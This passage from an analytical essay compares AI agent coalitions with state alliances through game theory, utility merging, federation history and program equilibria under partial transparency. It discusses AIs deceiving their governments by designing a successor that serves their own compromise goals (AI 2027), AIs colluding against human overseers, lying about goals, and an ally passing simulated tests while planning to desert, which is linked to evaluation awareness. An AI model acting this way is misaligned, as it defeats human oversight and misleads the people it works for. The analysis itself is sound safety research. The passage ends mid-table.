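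Suppose instead that A and B want the new agent to be fair, so they have it maximise whichever of the two utilities is lower. It must choose between a plan that gives each of them 4 and a coin flip between the first and third plans. The coin flip is worth 5.5 on average to each, so both prefer it. But however the coin lands, one of them ends up with only 1, so the merged agent values the coin flip at 1 and picks the plan that gives each of them 4. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how a powerful AI should combine people's preferences, concludes more generally that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone.

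The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving A all the weight is also efficient, but B would never agree to it. A and B still have to bargain, and each will compare what it is offered with what it could get by staying separate.

### When the agents disagree about the future

Harsanyi's result depends on shared beliefs. Andrew Critch showed that agents with different beliefs can both do better if the weights on their goals change over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

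No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake. Above that range it gives the whole cake to Alice, and below that range it gives the whole cake to Bob, whatever the cake's colour. An exact tie at the edge of the range does not help either.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a general rule for two agents that build a third. An efficient machine uses each founder's own beliefs to judge what is good for that founder. It also multiplies each founder's starting weight by the probability that the founder's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed:

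new weight of A : new weight of B = *w* × *P*<sub>A</sub>(observations) : (1 − *w*) × *P*<sub>B</sub>(observations).

If the founders have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. Dai had suggested in 2008 that the new AI should average the founders' beliefs and their utility functions separately. In the cake example, that AI would assign equal probabilities to red and green and split the cake, so Alice and Bob would each get 20 instead of the 27 they could have expected.

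Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, but A thinks X is 80% likely to attack within a year and B thinks it is 20% likely. If X attacks, the weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the merged agent switches from the middle plan to the first. If X doesn't attack, the weights are reversed and the merged agent switches to the third. Assuming the plans are worth the same whether or not X attacks, each founder expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, more than the certain 7 from the middle plan. But they can't both be right, and if A's estimate is correct, B's goals will get only 2.8 on average.

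After three correct predictions like this, A's weight would be 64 times B's. The merged agent can therefore almost stop pursuing the goals of a founder that predicts badly, even if no one breaks a promise or changes the agreement. Critch and Russell note that contracts based on such bets work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled, which the loser may not want to do. A complete merger removes this problem because the loser has already shut down.

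Critch's proof assumes that each founder knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If B suspects that A knows something about X, B should revise its estimate before accepting the bet. Critch suggests that agents might trade such information for influence, with B accepting a lower starting weight in exchange for what A knows.

### Lying about goals, or changing them

Each founder has a reason to misstate its goals. Suppose B triples the utilities it reports for the three plans, to 3, 21 and 30. With equal weights, the totals become 6.5, 14 and 15.5, so the merged agent picks the third plan. B's true utility is then 10 instead of 7, and A's is 1. In this example, multiplying by anything more than two is enough to change the result. If A also triples its figures, the second plan wins again, but each side then has a reason to exaggerate further.

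The agents could guard against this by agreeing to rescale both utility functions, whose units are arbitrary, so that each founder's worst plan has a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Tripling the figures would then have no effect.

Rescaling does not stop other lies. Critch points out that a party can exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Suppose both agents would get only 0.5 by staying separate, but B convinces A that B would get 8. B can then refuse the middle plan. If the merged agent instead chooses at random, taking the third plan one time in three and the middle plan otherwise, B gets 8 on average and A gets 5. A would accept this because it would get only 0.5 alone, but B's lie leaves it with 2 less than the middle plan would have given it.

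In 2025, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, gave an account of merging that centred on incentives like these. On the standard theory, agents that maximise expected utility would merge into another such agent, whose goals are a weighted average of theirs. Ngo objected that in general an agent can learn another's utilities only by asking, and the other could lie. Ngo also objected that a weighted average leaves no way to respect each side's interests separately. If Alice and Bob both value every additional slice of cake equally, the merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the higher weight. If their weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest extra consideration decides. Alice and Bob could agree to toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

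The objection about coin tosses is weaker if the handover is complete, because the new agent can toss the coin after the founders have shut down, when no loser is left to break the agreement. But Ngo doubted that real agents would give up all control. A married couple could in theory do best if one spouse made every decision with both people's interests in mind, but neither would trust the other with so much power. Each would keep some control, even if their decisions were sometimes inconsistent as a result. Ngo therefore expected agents to agree on procedures that give each a continuing say, such as votes, auctions or letting one party divide a good and the other choose.

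Dai replied that secure joint construction would solve the problem of trust, since neither founder would rule the other. Ngo answered that this would work only if the source code contained an explicit utility function, and that even then an agent could lie about its preferences and rewrite itself to match the lie. For example, it might claim that it gets very angry without extra cake, then change itself so that it does. Its partner could inspect the new version as closely as it liked and find no deception.

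Dai responded that the agents should base the merger on each side's original goals, which they could reconstruct from records of its training. A superintelligent AI might also guess another's real goals from simulations and its own knowledge of history. Ngo was unconvinced, because an equally intelligent agent can try as hard to deceive as its partner tries to detect deception. An agent's past behaviour may not reveal its real goals either, since it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from better concealment.

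Ngo's objection seems the stronger one when the agents meet as strangers of similar ability. Dai's proposal would work better if independent parties had kept training records since before either agent had a reason to falsify them. But if an agent changed its goals long ago for reasons unrelated to the merger, the founders would still have to decide which of its goals count, and records cannot settle that.

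### Agents without a separate goal to hand over

Two agents built on today's neural networks could not simply copy out their utility functions and average them, because whatever works as a goal in each agent may be spread across the same weights that store its knowledge and skills.

When commenters raised this in 2019, Dai answered that the agents would not need to write their goals as formulas. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode the goals, and train a successor to score well on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs that could do this might merge and outcompete AIs that could not, even if the merging AIs were slightly less intelligent. Dai also argued that AIs without utility functions could negotiate over a successor's values and build it jointly. This last version brings back some of the ambiguity of treaties. If the founders describe the successor's values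 in words, it may not interpret the words as they both intended in situations that neither foresaw.

Ngo thought that, to merge, agents need legible goals, which others can easily understand, more than they need utility functions. Companies can merge partly because each is supposed to maximise value for its shareholders. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because people treated the fairly simple interests of a dynasty as those of the whole country. By the same reasoning, a dictator could trade a country's cooperation for a seat on a ruling council more easily than a democracy could.

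If this is right, agents with simple goals would merge first, and others would come under pressure to simplify theirs. Dai saw a danger that humans, or AIs that faithfully served them, might turn themselves into simple maximisers to join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one, before they understood what they really wanted. Ngo thought the danger smaller, because most existing agents don't want simpler goals and would all have a reason to cooperate against the pressure.

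People's control over an AI could also prevent it from merging. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to people in a different way. Suppose two companies each control an AI, and the two AIs merge. If either company can change the merged agent, it can break the bargain, and if neither can, both have lost control of their AI. An alliance requires less, since each company could keep its own agent and withdraw it.

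### The handover

Agents that merge must also complete the handover to their successor. AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, depicts one attempt, in which an American AI and a Chinese AI propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The two governments believe it will serve both nations, but it is actually designed to pursue a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

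The scenario includes an argument that neither side would defect partway through. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the new AI on 30% of its own machines, as well as all of its rival's machines. Either side could hide a data centre that still ran its old AI, but once the new AI ran on most of that side's machines, it would help find the data centre.

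The argument assumes the new AI will follow the agreement. Suppose A and B start with 100 machines each and hand them over at the same pace.

| Handed over by each side | A's forces against B's if A defects and the new AI keeps to the agreement | A's forces against B's if the new AI secretly serves A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 100 against 100 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 130 against 70 |
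| 60% | 40 against 160 | 160 against 40 |
| 100% | 0 against 200 | 200 against 0 |

Each further step makes defection less attractive if the new AI is what both sides think it is, but makes B more helpless if the AI secretly serves A. The single check during construction therefore has to be very reliable, and its reliability depends on whether inspecting a program can show what it will do.

Misjudging a merger would also be worse than misjudging an ally, because an agent whose ally deserts still has its own forces. If an honest merger were still worth 10 and a fraudulent one −100, compared with −20 for resisting after an ally deserts, the agent would need to be about 89% sure the merger was honest before merging was better than standing aside.

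The founders also need to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goal they choose. *AI 2027* describes this as impossible today but predicts it will be easy once someone has worked out how to align superintelligent AI. *AI 2027 response*, a critique of the scenario, suggests that even a single AI might hesitate to build a successor without strong guarantees about the successor's goals. The critique also calls the deal between the two AIs implausible because one is much more powerful than the other.

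An imbalance of power does not by itself rule out a merger. Suppose the stronger agent has a 90% chance of winning a war, the prize is worth 10, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. War is then worth 7 to the stronger agent and −1 to the weaker. The agents could instead build a successor together, with a 90% chance that it adopts the stronger agent's goals and a 10% chance that it adopts the weaker's. This would be worth 9 to the stronger agent and 1 to the weaker, so both do better by avoiding the losses from war. But the gain shrinks if the stronger agent expects to win with few losses, and the two may disagree about who would win.

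Agents could also combine their operations without merging their goals. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario set in 2027 and written around the start of 2026, describes "something akin to a 'corporate merger'" between a Chinese AI and a stolen American one. To keep each other from defecting, they form an organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, spread throughout a Chinese company's research. Later the same month, the company freezes every copy of the American AI, while the Chinese one continues to run. If the two AIs had merged their goals, there would have been no separate American goal to switch off.

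### Federation among states

States come closest to merging when they form a federation for common defence. The members transfer control of foreign policy and most military force to a central government, but continue to exist and govern much of their own affairs. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations arise from a bargain. The politicians who propose one want to expand the territory they control, but cannot or do not want to do so by conquest. Those who accept give up some independence because they face a military or diplomatic threat from outside, or want to share in what the larger state could gain.

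The United States shows what a federation can add to an alliance. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress had to ask the states for money and soldiers and could not make them comply. The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax people directly and raise its own army, so a state could no longer leave the others to pay for its defence.

The founders of the United States also had to prevent states from exaggerating their claims. A census would determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives, which gave states a reason to overstate their populations. But the same count would determine their shares of certain taxes, which gave them a reason to report fewer people. *The Federalist* No. 54, generally attributed to James Madison, argued that these opposite interests would keep the count honest. AIs that merge could copy the idea by requiring any AI that claims a higher weight for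 its goals to contribute more resources. The American check was probably weak, since Congress seldom levied those taxes.

Federations resemble Ngo's continuing procedures more than Dai's merger. The American states kept their own governments, militias and votes, rather than fixing the weight of each state's interests once and then dissolving, so they still had some of the problems of allies. New England largely opposed the War of 1812 against Britain, and the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to supply the militia that the federal government requested. The governors saw the union as entrapping their states in a war, and the federal government saw their refusal as abandonment. In 1860 and 1861, eleven states tried to secede.

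A common enemy does not always persuade states to unite. On 16 June 1940, as the German army overran France, the British government offered to unite the two countries, with common citizenship and one war cabinet. Several French ministers feared that France would become a British dominion, and Marshal Pétain reportedly called the proposal "fusion with a corpse". The French cabinet did not accept it, and the prime minister resigned that evening. By then France had few forces left to contribute. An aggressor that sees a union forming may also attack before it is complete.

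## The view that coalitions of AI agents would be no firmer than alliances of states

A federation can tax its members and send troops against one that tries to leave, but AI agents that stayed separate would have no government of their own above them. Sceptics think they would also lack things that help states keep promises, such as a fixed territory, a lasting identity and slow, visible changes in power. An agent needs some mechanism to commit itself to anything, and being made of software does not by itself provide one. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes practical problems with the mechanisms that advanced AI systems could use.

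Much of this debate is about whether AIs would combine against humans, who would be the weaker side. But an alliance against an expansionist agent X has to hold against an opponent that may be as capable as its members, which changes what some of the arguments prove.

### Many partners with different jobs

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, rejects the assumption that advanced AIs would inevitably act as one. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) deals with highly capable AI systems that answer people's questions. Any of them might lie, and they might all tell the same lie. Drexler lists the conditions that would help or hinder them:

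| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the plan |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free between any two | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe |
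| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared |

Designers can choose the right-hand column, and Drexler thinks they often have practical reasons to, because they can get better answers by having different systems compete to make proposals and others look for faults. If each system is 95% likely to go along with a plot, independently of the rest, and one refusal exposes it, the plot has a 77% chance of success with five systems, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty.

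An open alliance against X would mostly fall in the left-hand column. Its members could talk freely, watch each other's actions and deal with each other repeatedly, and they might be able to manage without a defector. Drexler's argument therefore applies better to secret plots under supervision than to defence pacts. It still applies to a coalition that needs every member, especially if the members come from rival developers and do different jobs.

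Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, disagrees. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Robin Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk*, he argues that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humans out. He thinks it would be strange for such capable agents to find no way to cooperate if all of them could gain by it. But intelligence alone doesn't remove the incentive to leave the fighting to others. His argument holds only if the AIs can find a way to make their help conditional on each other's, which the sceptics dispute.

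### Allies that are copies of each other

AI agents might be far more alike than any two states. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, suggests in the same discussion of Hanson's essay that rival factions of AIs may never form, because the AIs may all be copies of one model or products of similar training. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In the comments, AI researcher Abram Demski argues that even thousands of AI companies would all use similar methods and data.

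Similar allies are easier to predict, but they are also likely to fail together. In the earlier example, three independent allies that were each 80% reliable had only a 51% chance of all turning up. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80%, well above the 60% that made resistance worth the risk. But if the coalition needs only one ally, the chance of getting one is 80% with copies and 99% with independent allies. Copies therefore help most when a coalition needs every member, but they remove the safety of having different partners.

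Two copies with the same training may also want different things. If both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, neither loses when the other makes them, but if each wants to make the most paperclips itself, they are rivals even though the files that define them are identical. Human twins can have the same problem to a lesser degree. *AGIs as collectives* describes a population of generally intelligent AIs that may start out identical yet be individually motivated by large-scale goals.

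In one thought experiment, billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann work on servers around the world and might decide together that they should be in charge. A sceptic replied that cooperating with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial, and that most of the copies would end up working for whichever group of people had created them or worked most closely with them. Holden Karnofsky argues that a hostile population of AIs as large as humanity would threaten civilisation. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly questions his assumption that so many AIs could coordinate smoothly.

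Copies of one model probably have an advantage over states in keeping alliances, but only if their goals refer to the same outcomes and their different owners, instructions and experiences don't make those goals diverge.

### Finding and punishing a deserter

When Dai argued in 2019 that AIs would coordinate easily, one commenter replied that coordination might be much harder for them than for people. People have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a government or act anonymously, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear. The commenter added that AIs could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans, so they would have less in common and find it harder to predict one another.

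States are even easier to find than people. In the earlier example of a treaty that tied a government's hands, fighting for the ally was worth −8 and deserting −3, so a penalty of 6 for desertion was enough to make the government fight. Suppose an AI agent faces the same choice but can hide, so its allies manage to punish it only half the time. The expected penalty is 3, which makes desertion worth −6, so the agent deserts. The allies would have to punish desertion more than five times in six for the threat to work.

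Reputation would also restrain AI agents less than it restrains states. France couldn't break a treaty and then present itself as a new country, but a program could change its name, or its owner could retire it and start another. Potential partners could protect themselves by refusing to trust newcomers, but honest newcomers would then find no allies either.

An agent can't disappear as easily as the argument suggests, though. A large model needs specialised chips and a great deal of electricity to run, so there are far fewer places to hide the running system than to hide the file that contains the model. AI data centres have fixed locations, but Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a study of possible conflict between AIs and humans, that they may be inside cities, where an attack could kill many people. Goldstein also suggests that AIs could punish one another, for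 instance by using cyberattacks as sanctions or by raising money for an AI police force.

Allies could also collect the penalty in advance. An agent could deposit assets worth 6 with someone its partners trust and forfeit them if it deserts, so nobody would have to find it afterwards. The deposit works as well as the treaty penalty did if the holder is honest and survives the war. Without an arrangement like this, states are easier to punish than AI agents.

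### Promises outside the law

A company that deploys an AI agent can enforce its contracts in court, but an AI that planned to seize power illegally could not. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this gives humans an advantage in making deals with AIs, because humans can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. An AI that aims to break the law and deceive people also gives other AIs a reason to doubt its promises. Davidson compares this to revolutions, in which the victors often turn on one another after they have undermined the rule of law.

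Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, answers that the AIs would try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after they won, rather than rely on promises. Suppose A and B defeat their opponent and hold 10 units each. If A would lose 4 units in taking B's 10, it would come out 6 ahead, whatever it had promised. If B keeps enough forces to raise that loss to 12, A would end up 2 behind and has no reason to attack. Finnveden accepts that if such arrangements were very difficult to make, a joint takeover would be meaningfully less likely.

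States already protect themselves from former allies in this way, by staying armed. Finnveden's answer explains how AIs without courts might cooperate, but their promises would still be no firmer than those of states. Such cooperation would also do little to protect a weak agent, which has too few forces to increase an attacker's losses.

Davidson's argument is about outlaws, but a coalition that resists an expansionist agent can be within the law. Its members may be working for companies and governments that can sue each other, freeze each other's accounts or cancel contracts for computing power. In ordinary times, those members would have more outside enforcement than states have ever had. But courts act on the owners, who may not know what their agents have promised, and an agreement between agents in different countries, like one between governments, has no higher authority to enforce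 it. If the expansionist agent becomes strong enough to take control of the legal system, the allies also lose the courts' protection just when they need it.

### Partners that change between the promise and the attack

Goldstein is mainly concerned with the commitment problem that Savic and Shirkey see behind balancing, in which a rising side can't credibly promise to stay content with its present share. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both sides know everything about each other. Goldstein's argument concerns AIs and humans, but two AI agents with different prospects would face the same problem.

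Suppose A and B have driven off X and have 10 units to share now and 90 more over the following years. They are evenly matched, and a war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units and give the winner the rest. Fighting immediately is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each, while an even split is worth 50, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose B expects an upgrade that will raise its chance of winning a later war to 90%. A war over the remaining 90 units would then be worth 0.9 × 72 = 64.8 to B, so B would not settle for less, and A would get at most 25.2. Even if B gives A all of the first 10 units, A ends up with at most 35.2, which is less than the 40 it can expect by attacking before the upgrade. Both can foresee this while X is still a threat, so both have a reason to hold forces back from the common defence.

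A smaller upgrade would not give A a reason to attack. If B's chance rose only to 70%, a later war would be worth 50.4 to B, so peace could leave A with as much as 49.6. This fits Fearon's argument, which Goldstein cites, that rational opponents can bargain through continuous shifts in power, while sudden shifts are more dangerous.

Power can shift suddenly between states. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. But a state usually needs years to build railways, arms factories or reactors, and its rivals can watch. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power faster as developers train them with more data and computation. The systems may also acquire some abilities abruptly, and might use their abilities to improve themselves.

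This problem would disappear if B could bind its upgraded version to the even split. Goldstein's argument therefore depends on whether a commitment can survive an upgrade, and an upgrade that rewrites B's program could also remove the promise. B could postpone the upgrade, at the risk of falling behind X. It could also give A the same upgrade, which would keep them evenly matched, but B would have to give up the chance to dominate. States mostly lack this second remedy because an industrial economy is much harder to hand over than software.

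### Judging strength and recognising an attack

Goldstein also expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, the systems' internal workings are hard to interpret, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects fighting to yield 56% of the prize's original value, and no peaceful division can give both sides that much.

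A coalition against X would have similar trouble judging how strong X is, and therefore how many members it needs. AIs might be better than humans at judging other AIs' abilities, especially if they are built alike. But X would have strong reasons to hide or exaggerate its abilities.

People who expect AIs to read each other's source code may underestimate how hard that is. One sceptic compares it to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. A partner that can see the billions of numbers in a network's weights doesn't necessarily understand them. But a partner with a full copy of an AI can run it many times under different conditions, which nobody can do with a brain scan. The sceptic replies that other AIs would find it as hard as humans do to keep a capable AI safely contained during such tests.

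Allies also have to agree on what they are promising to resist. Goldstein draws on Schelling's idea of focal points, conspicuous features such as a river, a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons that let people coordinate without discussing them. AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians, so many familiar limits on war would have no obvious equivalent.

Goldstein illustrates this with a Stag Hunt between two opponents who would both prefer a limited war. Mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each, and mutual total war 0.1. A side that wages total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and leaves the enemy with 0. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. A clear and familiar limit can raise that estimate above 50%, and without one each side may expect the other to wage total war.

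A defence pact between AI agents would have the same difficulty with its central clause, because the members would have to define an attack. Everyone can see an army cross a border, but X might instead rent more computing power, lure away its rivals' customers, copy their data or take over a few servers at a time. X could choose whichever of these steps the members had left out of their definition. States face this problem too, as Savic and Shirkey's account of small gains shows, but borders give them a better starting point for defining an attack.

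### Shared interest without special tools

AIs might be able to ally without enforcement or code they can read. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, comments in the discussion of Buterin's critique that humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligent AI because they could neither enforce nor verify it. Ruthenis argues more broadly that AIs with conflicting goals would combine against humans for ordinary reasons. Powerful people and countries that hate each other have often cooperated to exploit someone weaker, without being able to read each other's minds.

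Ruthenis attributes this to how often the parties can talk. In one example, two rival colonial powers want a tribe's land, and the tribe makes one of them an attractive offer of help against the other. But before that power meets the tribe again, it meets its rival many times. It hints at the offer to win some other point, the rival learns of it and makes a better one, and the two powers divide the land. They can do this without being loyal to each other, as long as they negotiate faster and with more understanding than the tribe can.

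In the discussion of *Why not wait on AI risk*, Kokotajlo notes that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world with relatively little conflict over the spoils. Anyone in a colonised country who predicted that the laws keeping order among Europeans would protect them too would have been disastrously wrong. Hanson replies that AIs would start out within human society, each working for particular people, and doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against humanity.

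These are good reasons to think that AIs could make deals without any special technology, but weaker reasons to expect firm alliances against X. The tribe in Ruthenis's story loses because it is slow and poorly informed. X would negotiate as fast as its victims, and could offer each of them more for its help than the others could. If better communication leads to many quick deals between AIs, some of those deals could be with the aggressor.

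Kokotajlo's colonial example has the same limit. In 1900, eight powers fought on the same side in China during the Boxer Rebellion. In 1914 two of them, Germany and Austria-Hungary, went to war with four of the others. The eight had been able to cooperate against a weak opponent without relying on each other for survival, and they remained as suspicious of one another as before.

Kokotajlo asks what would happen if humans and all but one of the AIs joined forces to defeat the remaining AI. The survivors would need to decide whom to move against next, and Kokotajlo expects the humans to become a liability as the AIs' power grows. A weaker AI in a coalition would face the same risk, since it might help defeat a rival and then find that its allies no longer needed it.

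### If coordination improves slowly

Another view is that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually. AIs would differ in how well they coordinate, just as people do, and the best might be only modestly better than humans when people begin to hand important decisions to AIs. People could then see power becoming more concentrated and respond before the AIs acted as a single bloc. For some time, coalitions of AI agents would closely resemble alliances of states, though with slightly better communication.

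Dai offers a general reason to expect more than that. Biological evolution, which produced human minds, explored only a small part of what is possible. AI designers can search much more widely, and some of the minds they find should be far better at coordinating. Developers would have a reason to choose those minds because coordination is useful in competition. One objection is that competition can also reward an agent that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing, as it often does in nature. Dai answers that the advantage belongs to agents that have a way to ensure cooperation is mutual. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such a mechanism works.

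Coalitions could become possible suddenly even if each agent improves gradually. Suppose an agent needs all three of its allies to turn up, and will resist only if the chance that they all will is above 60%. When each ally is 84% reliable, that chance is 59% and the agent stays out. At 85%, it is 61% and the agent joins. Anyone tracking the agents' average reliability would see only a small improvement, so slow progress gives less warning than it seems to. However, a coalition this close to the threshold would also be easy to break.

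### States and AI agents compared

States change governments but usually last for decades or centuries, so they have many chances to reward or punish one another. But developers may replace an AI agent within a year or two. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, players who punish a defection forever can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one in three. An agent that expects to be switched off before the next round has no selfish reason to keep its word.

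An agent's file can survive unchanged for as long as someone stores it, so a restored agent, unlike any cabinet, could keep a promise it had made many years earlier. An agent might also care about what its successor achieves, which would give it a reason to keep its promises even when it was about to be retired. States have the advantage of longevity today, but AI agents might gain it if their owners preserved both the programs and their goals.

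| Difference | States | AI agents | Which can make firmer alliances, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One lasting state, known to everyone | Can copy themselves or change names | States, because a broken promise stays attached to the state that broke it |
| Punishability | Fixed land, people and trade | Can hide, but need chips and power | States, unless agents leave deposits |
| Lifespan | Long, but with changing governments | Often short, but can be stored unchanged | States for now; possibly AI agents later |
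| Speed of change | Usually years | Possibly a single upgrade | States, because allies have time to adjust their bargain |
| Similarity of partners | Different histories and interests | May be copies or have similar training | AI agents, if their goals refer to the same outcomes |
| Outside enforcement | No court with power over them | Courts can act on their owners | AI agents within a working legal system; neither outside one |

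Whether the differences that favour states can be changed matters more than how many there are. A government can't make its country younger, easier to copy or more like its neighbour, but the owners of AI agents can give each agent a registered identity, require deposits, limit upgrades during an alliance and store old versions. These measures would remove some of the states' advantages, although they would also make the agents slower to improve and easier for an opponent to find.

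## Whether inspecting an ally shows what it will do

Deposits and registered identities can penalise desertion, but an agent can't learn from them what its ally will do when X attacks. People who expect AI agents to form firm alliances assume that an agent can find this out by reading its ally's program, but sceptics doubt it. Others warn that a disloyal ally could learn to pass inspections, which would leave its partner more trusting than if no inspection had taken place.

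### Changes that a partner cannot see

Most work on program games assumes that each program reads its partner's complete code. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to partial transparency, in which a program receives only a signal about its partner. The signal is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the partner is running one program and a 30% chance that it is running another. At one extreme, the signal identifies the partner's program exactly, as in the setting where two DupocBots cooperate. At the other, every program produces the same signal, so the players learn nothing about each other and are effectively back in the original game.

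Between these extremes, much depends on whether a player can deviate undetectably. To meet this definition, whatever program the player has submitted and whatever signal it receives about its partner, it must be able to switch to a program that takes any chosen action and still sends the partner the same signal. Every set of programs that look alike to the partner must therefore include at least one that resists X and one that stands aside.

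Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can deviate in this way, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that players don't choose their programs or actions at random.) Inspection then adds nothing to what the players could achieve without it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma version of the opening example illustrates the proof. Each agent gets 10 if both resist X and −2 if both stand aside. If only one resists, it gets −20 and the other gets 12. Suppose A and B have submitted programs that lead both to resist, and that this is an equilibrium. B can switch to a program that stands aside but sends A the same signal. A's program receives only the signal, so it still resists, and B gets 12 instead of 10. B gains by changing only its own program, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was an equilibrium. The same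 argument excludes every outcome in which a player could have done better in the original game by changing only its own action. Nash equilibria of the original game remain stable here, as they do when programs read each other's full code.

Economists have a similar result about employment contracts. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that an extra signal about a worker can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the worker did.

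An ally can pass every test and still desert in a real war. Suppose A can't make sense of B's neural network but can run a copy of it through 10,000 simulated attacks by X, and the copy resists every time. B might resist X in any attack, or it might resist in all 10,000 simulations but stand aside in the real war, which differs from every simulation in some respect. A can't tell from the record which version of B it has as an ally, so it can't make its help depend on that. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter a deserter only if it can't distinguish the real situation from a test. They connect this to evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

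A two-member alliance can fail even if only one member can deviate undetectably. Suppose A's program is completely open and B's is not. In any pure equilibrium, B must take its best action in the original game, given what A does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's best action is to stand aside. A would get −20 by resisting alone and at least −2 by standing aside, so it stands aside too.

The theorem is less of a problem if the members want to fight together. In the Stag Hunt version of the example, B gets 10 by resisting alongside A and −2 by standing aside, so it has no reason to make a hidden change. Joint resistance is a Nash equilibrium of the original game and remains one. But joint inaction is also an equilibrium, and B could send the same signal in either case, so A can't tell from it which to expect. This kind of inspection therefore can't prevent buck-passing or reduce distrust.

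The theorem also assumes that B's change is completely invisible, and the picture improves quickly if it is not. Suppose A's inspection exposes a disloyal version of B with probability *d*, and A stays out of the war if it does. By cheating, B can expect

12(1 − *d*) − 2*d* = 12 − 14*d*,

which is less than 10 if *d* is above one seventh. Even an inspection that misses five cheats out of six would deter B. If X offers B a reward that raises the value of successful desertion to 30, the inspection has to catch more than 62.5% of cheats.

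### How much an ally has to reveal

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on partial transparency, using eight programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. These included a program that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. Each program received a signal that gave more probability to programs resembling its actual partner. One set of experiments counted two programs as similar if they acted alike against most opponents, and the other set did so if few edits were needed to make their code identical.

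The researchers varied the transparency level, which is the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also varied the caution level, which is how sure a program must be that its partner is suitable before it cooperates. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common.

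Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. If there are initially eight equally likely programs, a signal at that level leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely ones.

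Less cautious programs needed much less information to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six programs, and 0.07 for signals based on code, which leaves about as much as a choice among seven. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

However, populations cycled without settling at a few low levels of transparency. A few results also depend on an unsolved problem in logic about the length of certain proofs. Under the less convenient answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

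These findings are compatible with the theorem because the signals in the experiments were honest. Each signal came from a program's real behaviour or real code, and no two of the eight programs acted alike against all eight, so none could defect while sending another program's signal. An AI agent might reveal far more about itself, such as its developer, its training methods and its answers to a million questions, and still leave open what it would do when X attacked. The amount of information an ally reveals matters less than whether its signal would be different if it were going to desert.

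A program that acts on a misleading signal loses the protection DupocBot has under full transparency. It may correctly prove that the programs indicated by the signal would cooperate, but then meet a different one.

### Four questions about an ally

"Reading an ally's program" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an agent could have some of them without the others.

| What A needs to know about B | How B could still desert if A knew only this |
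|---|---|
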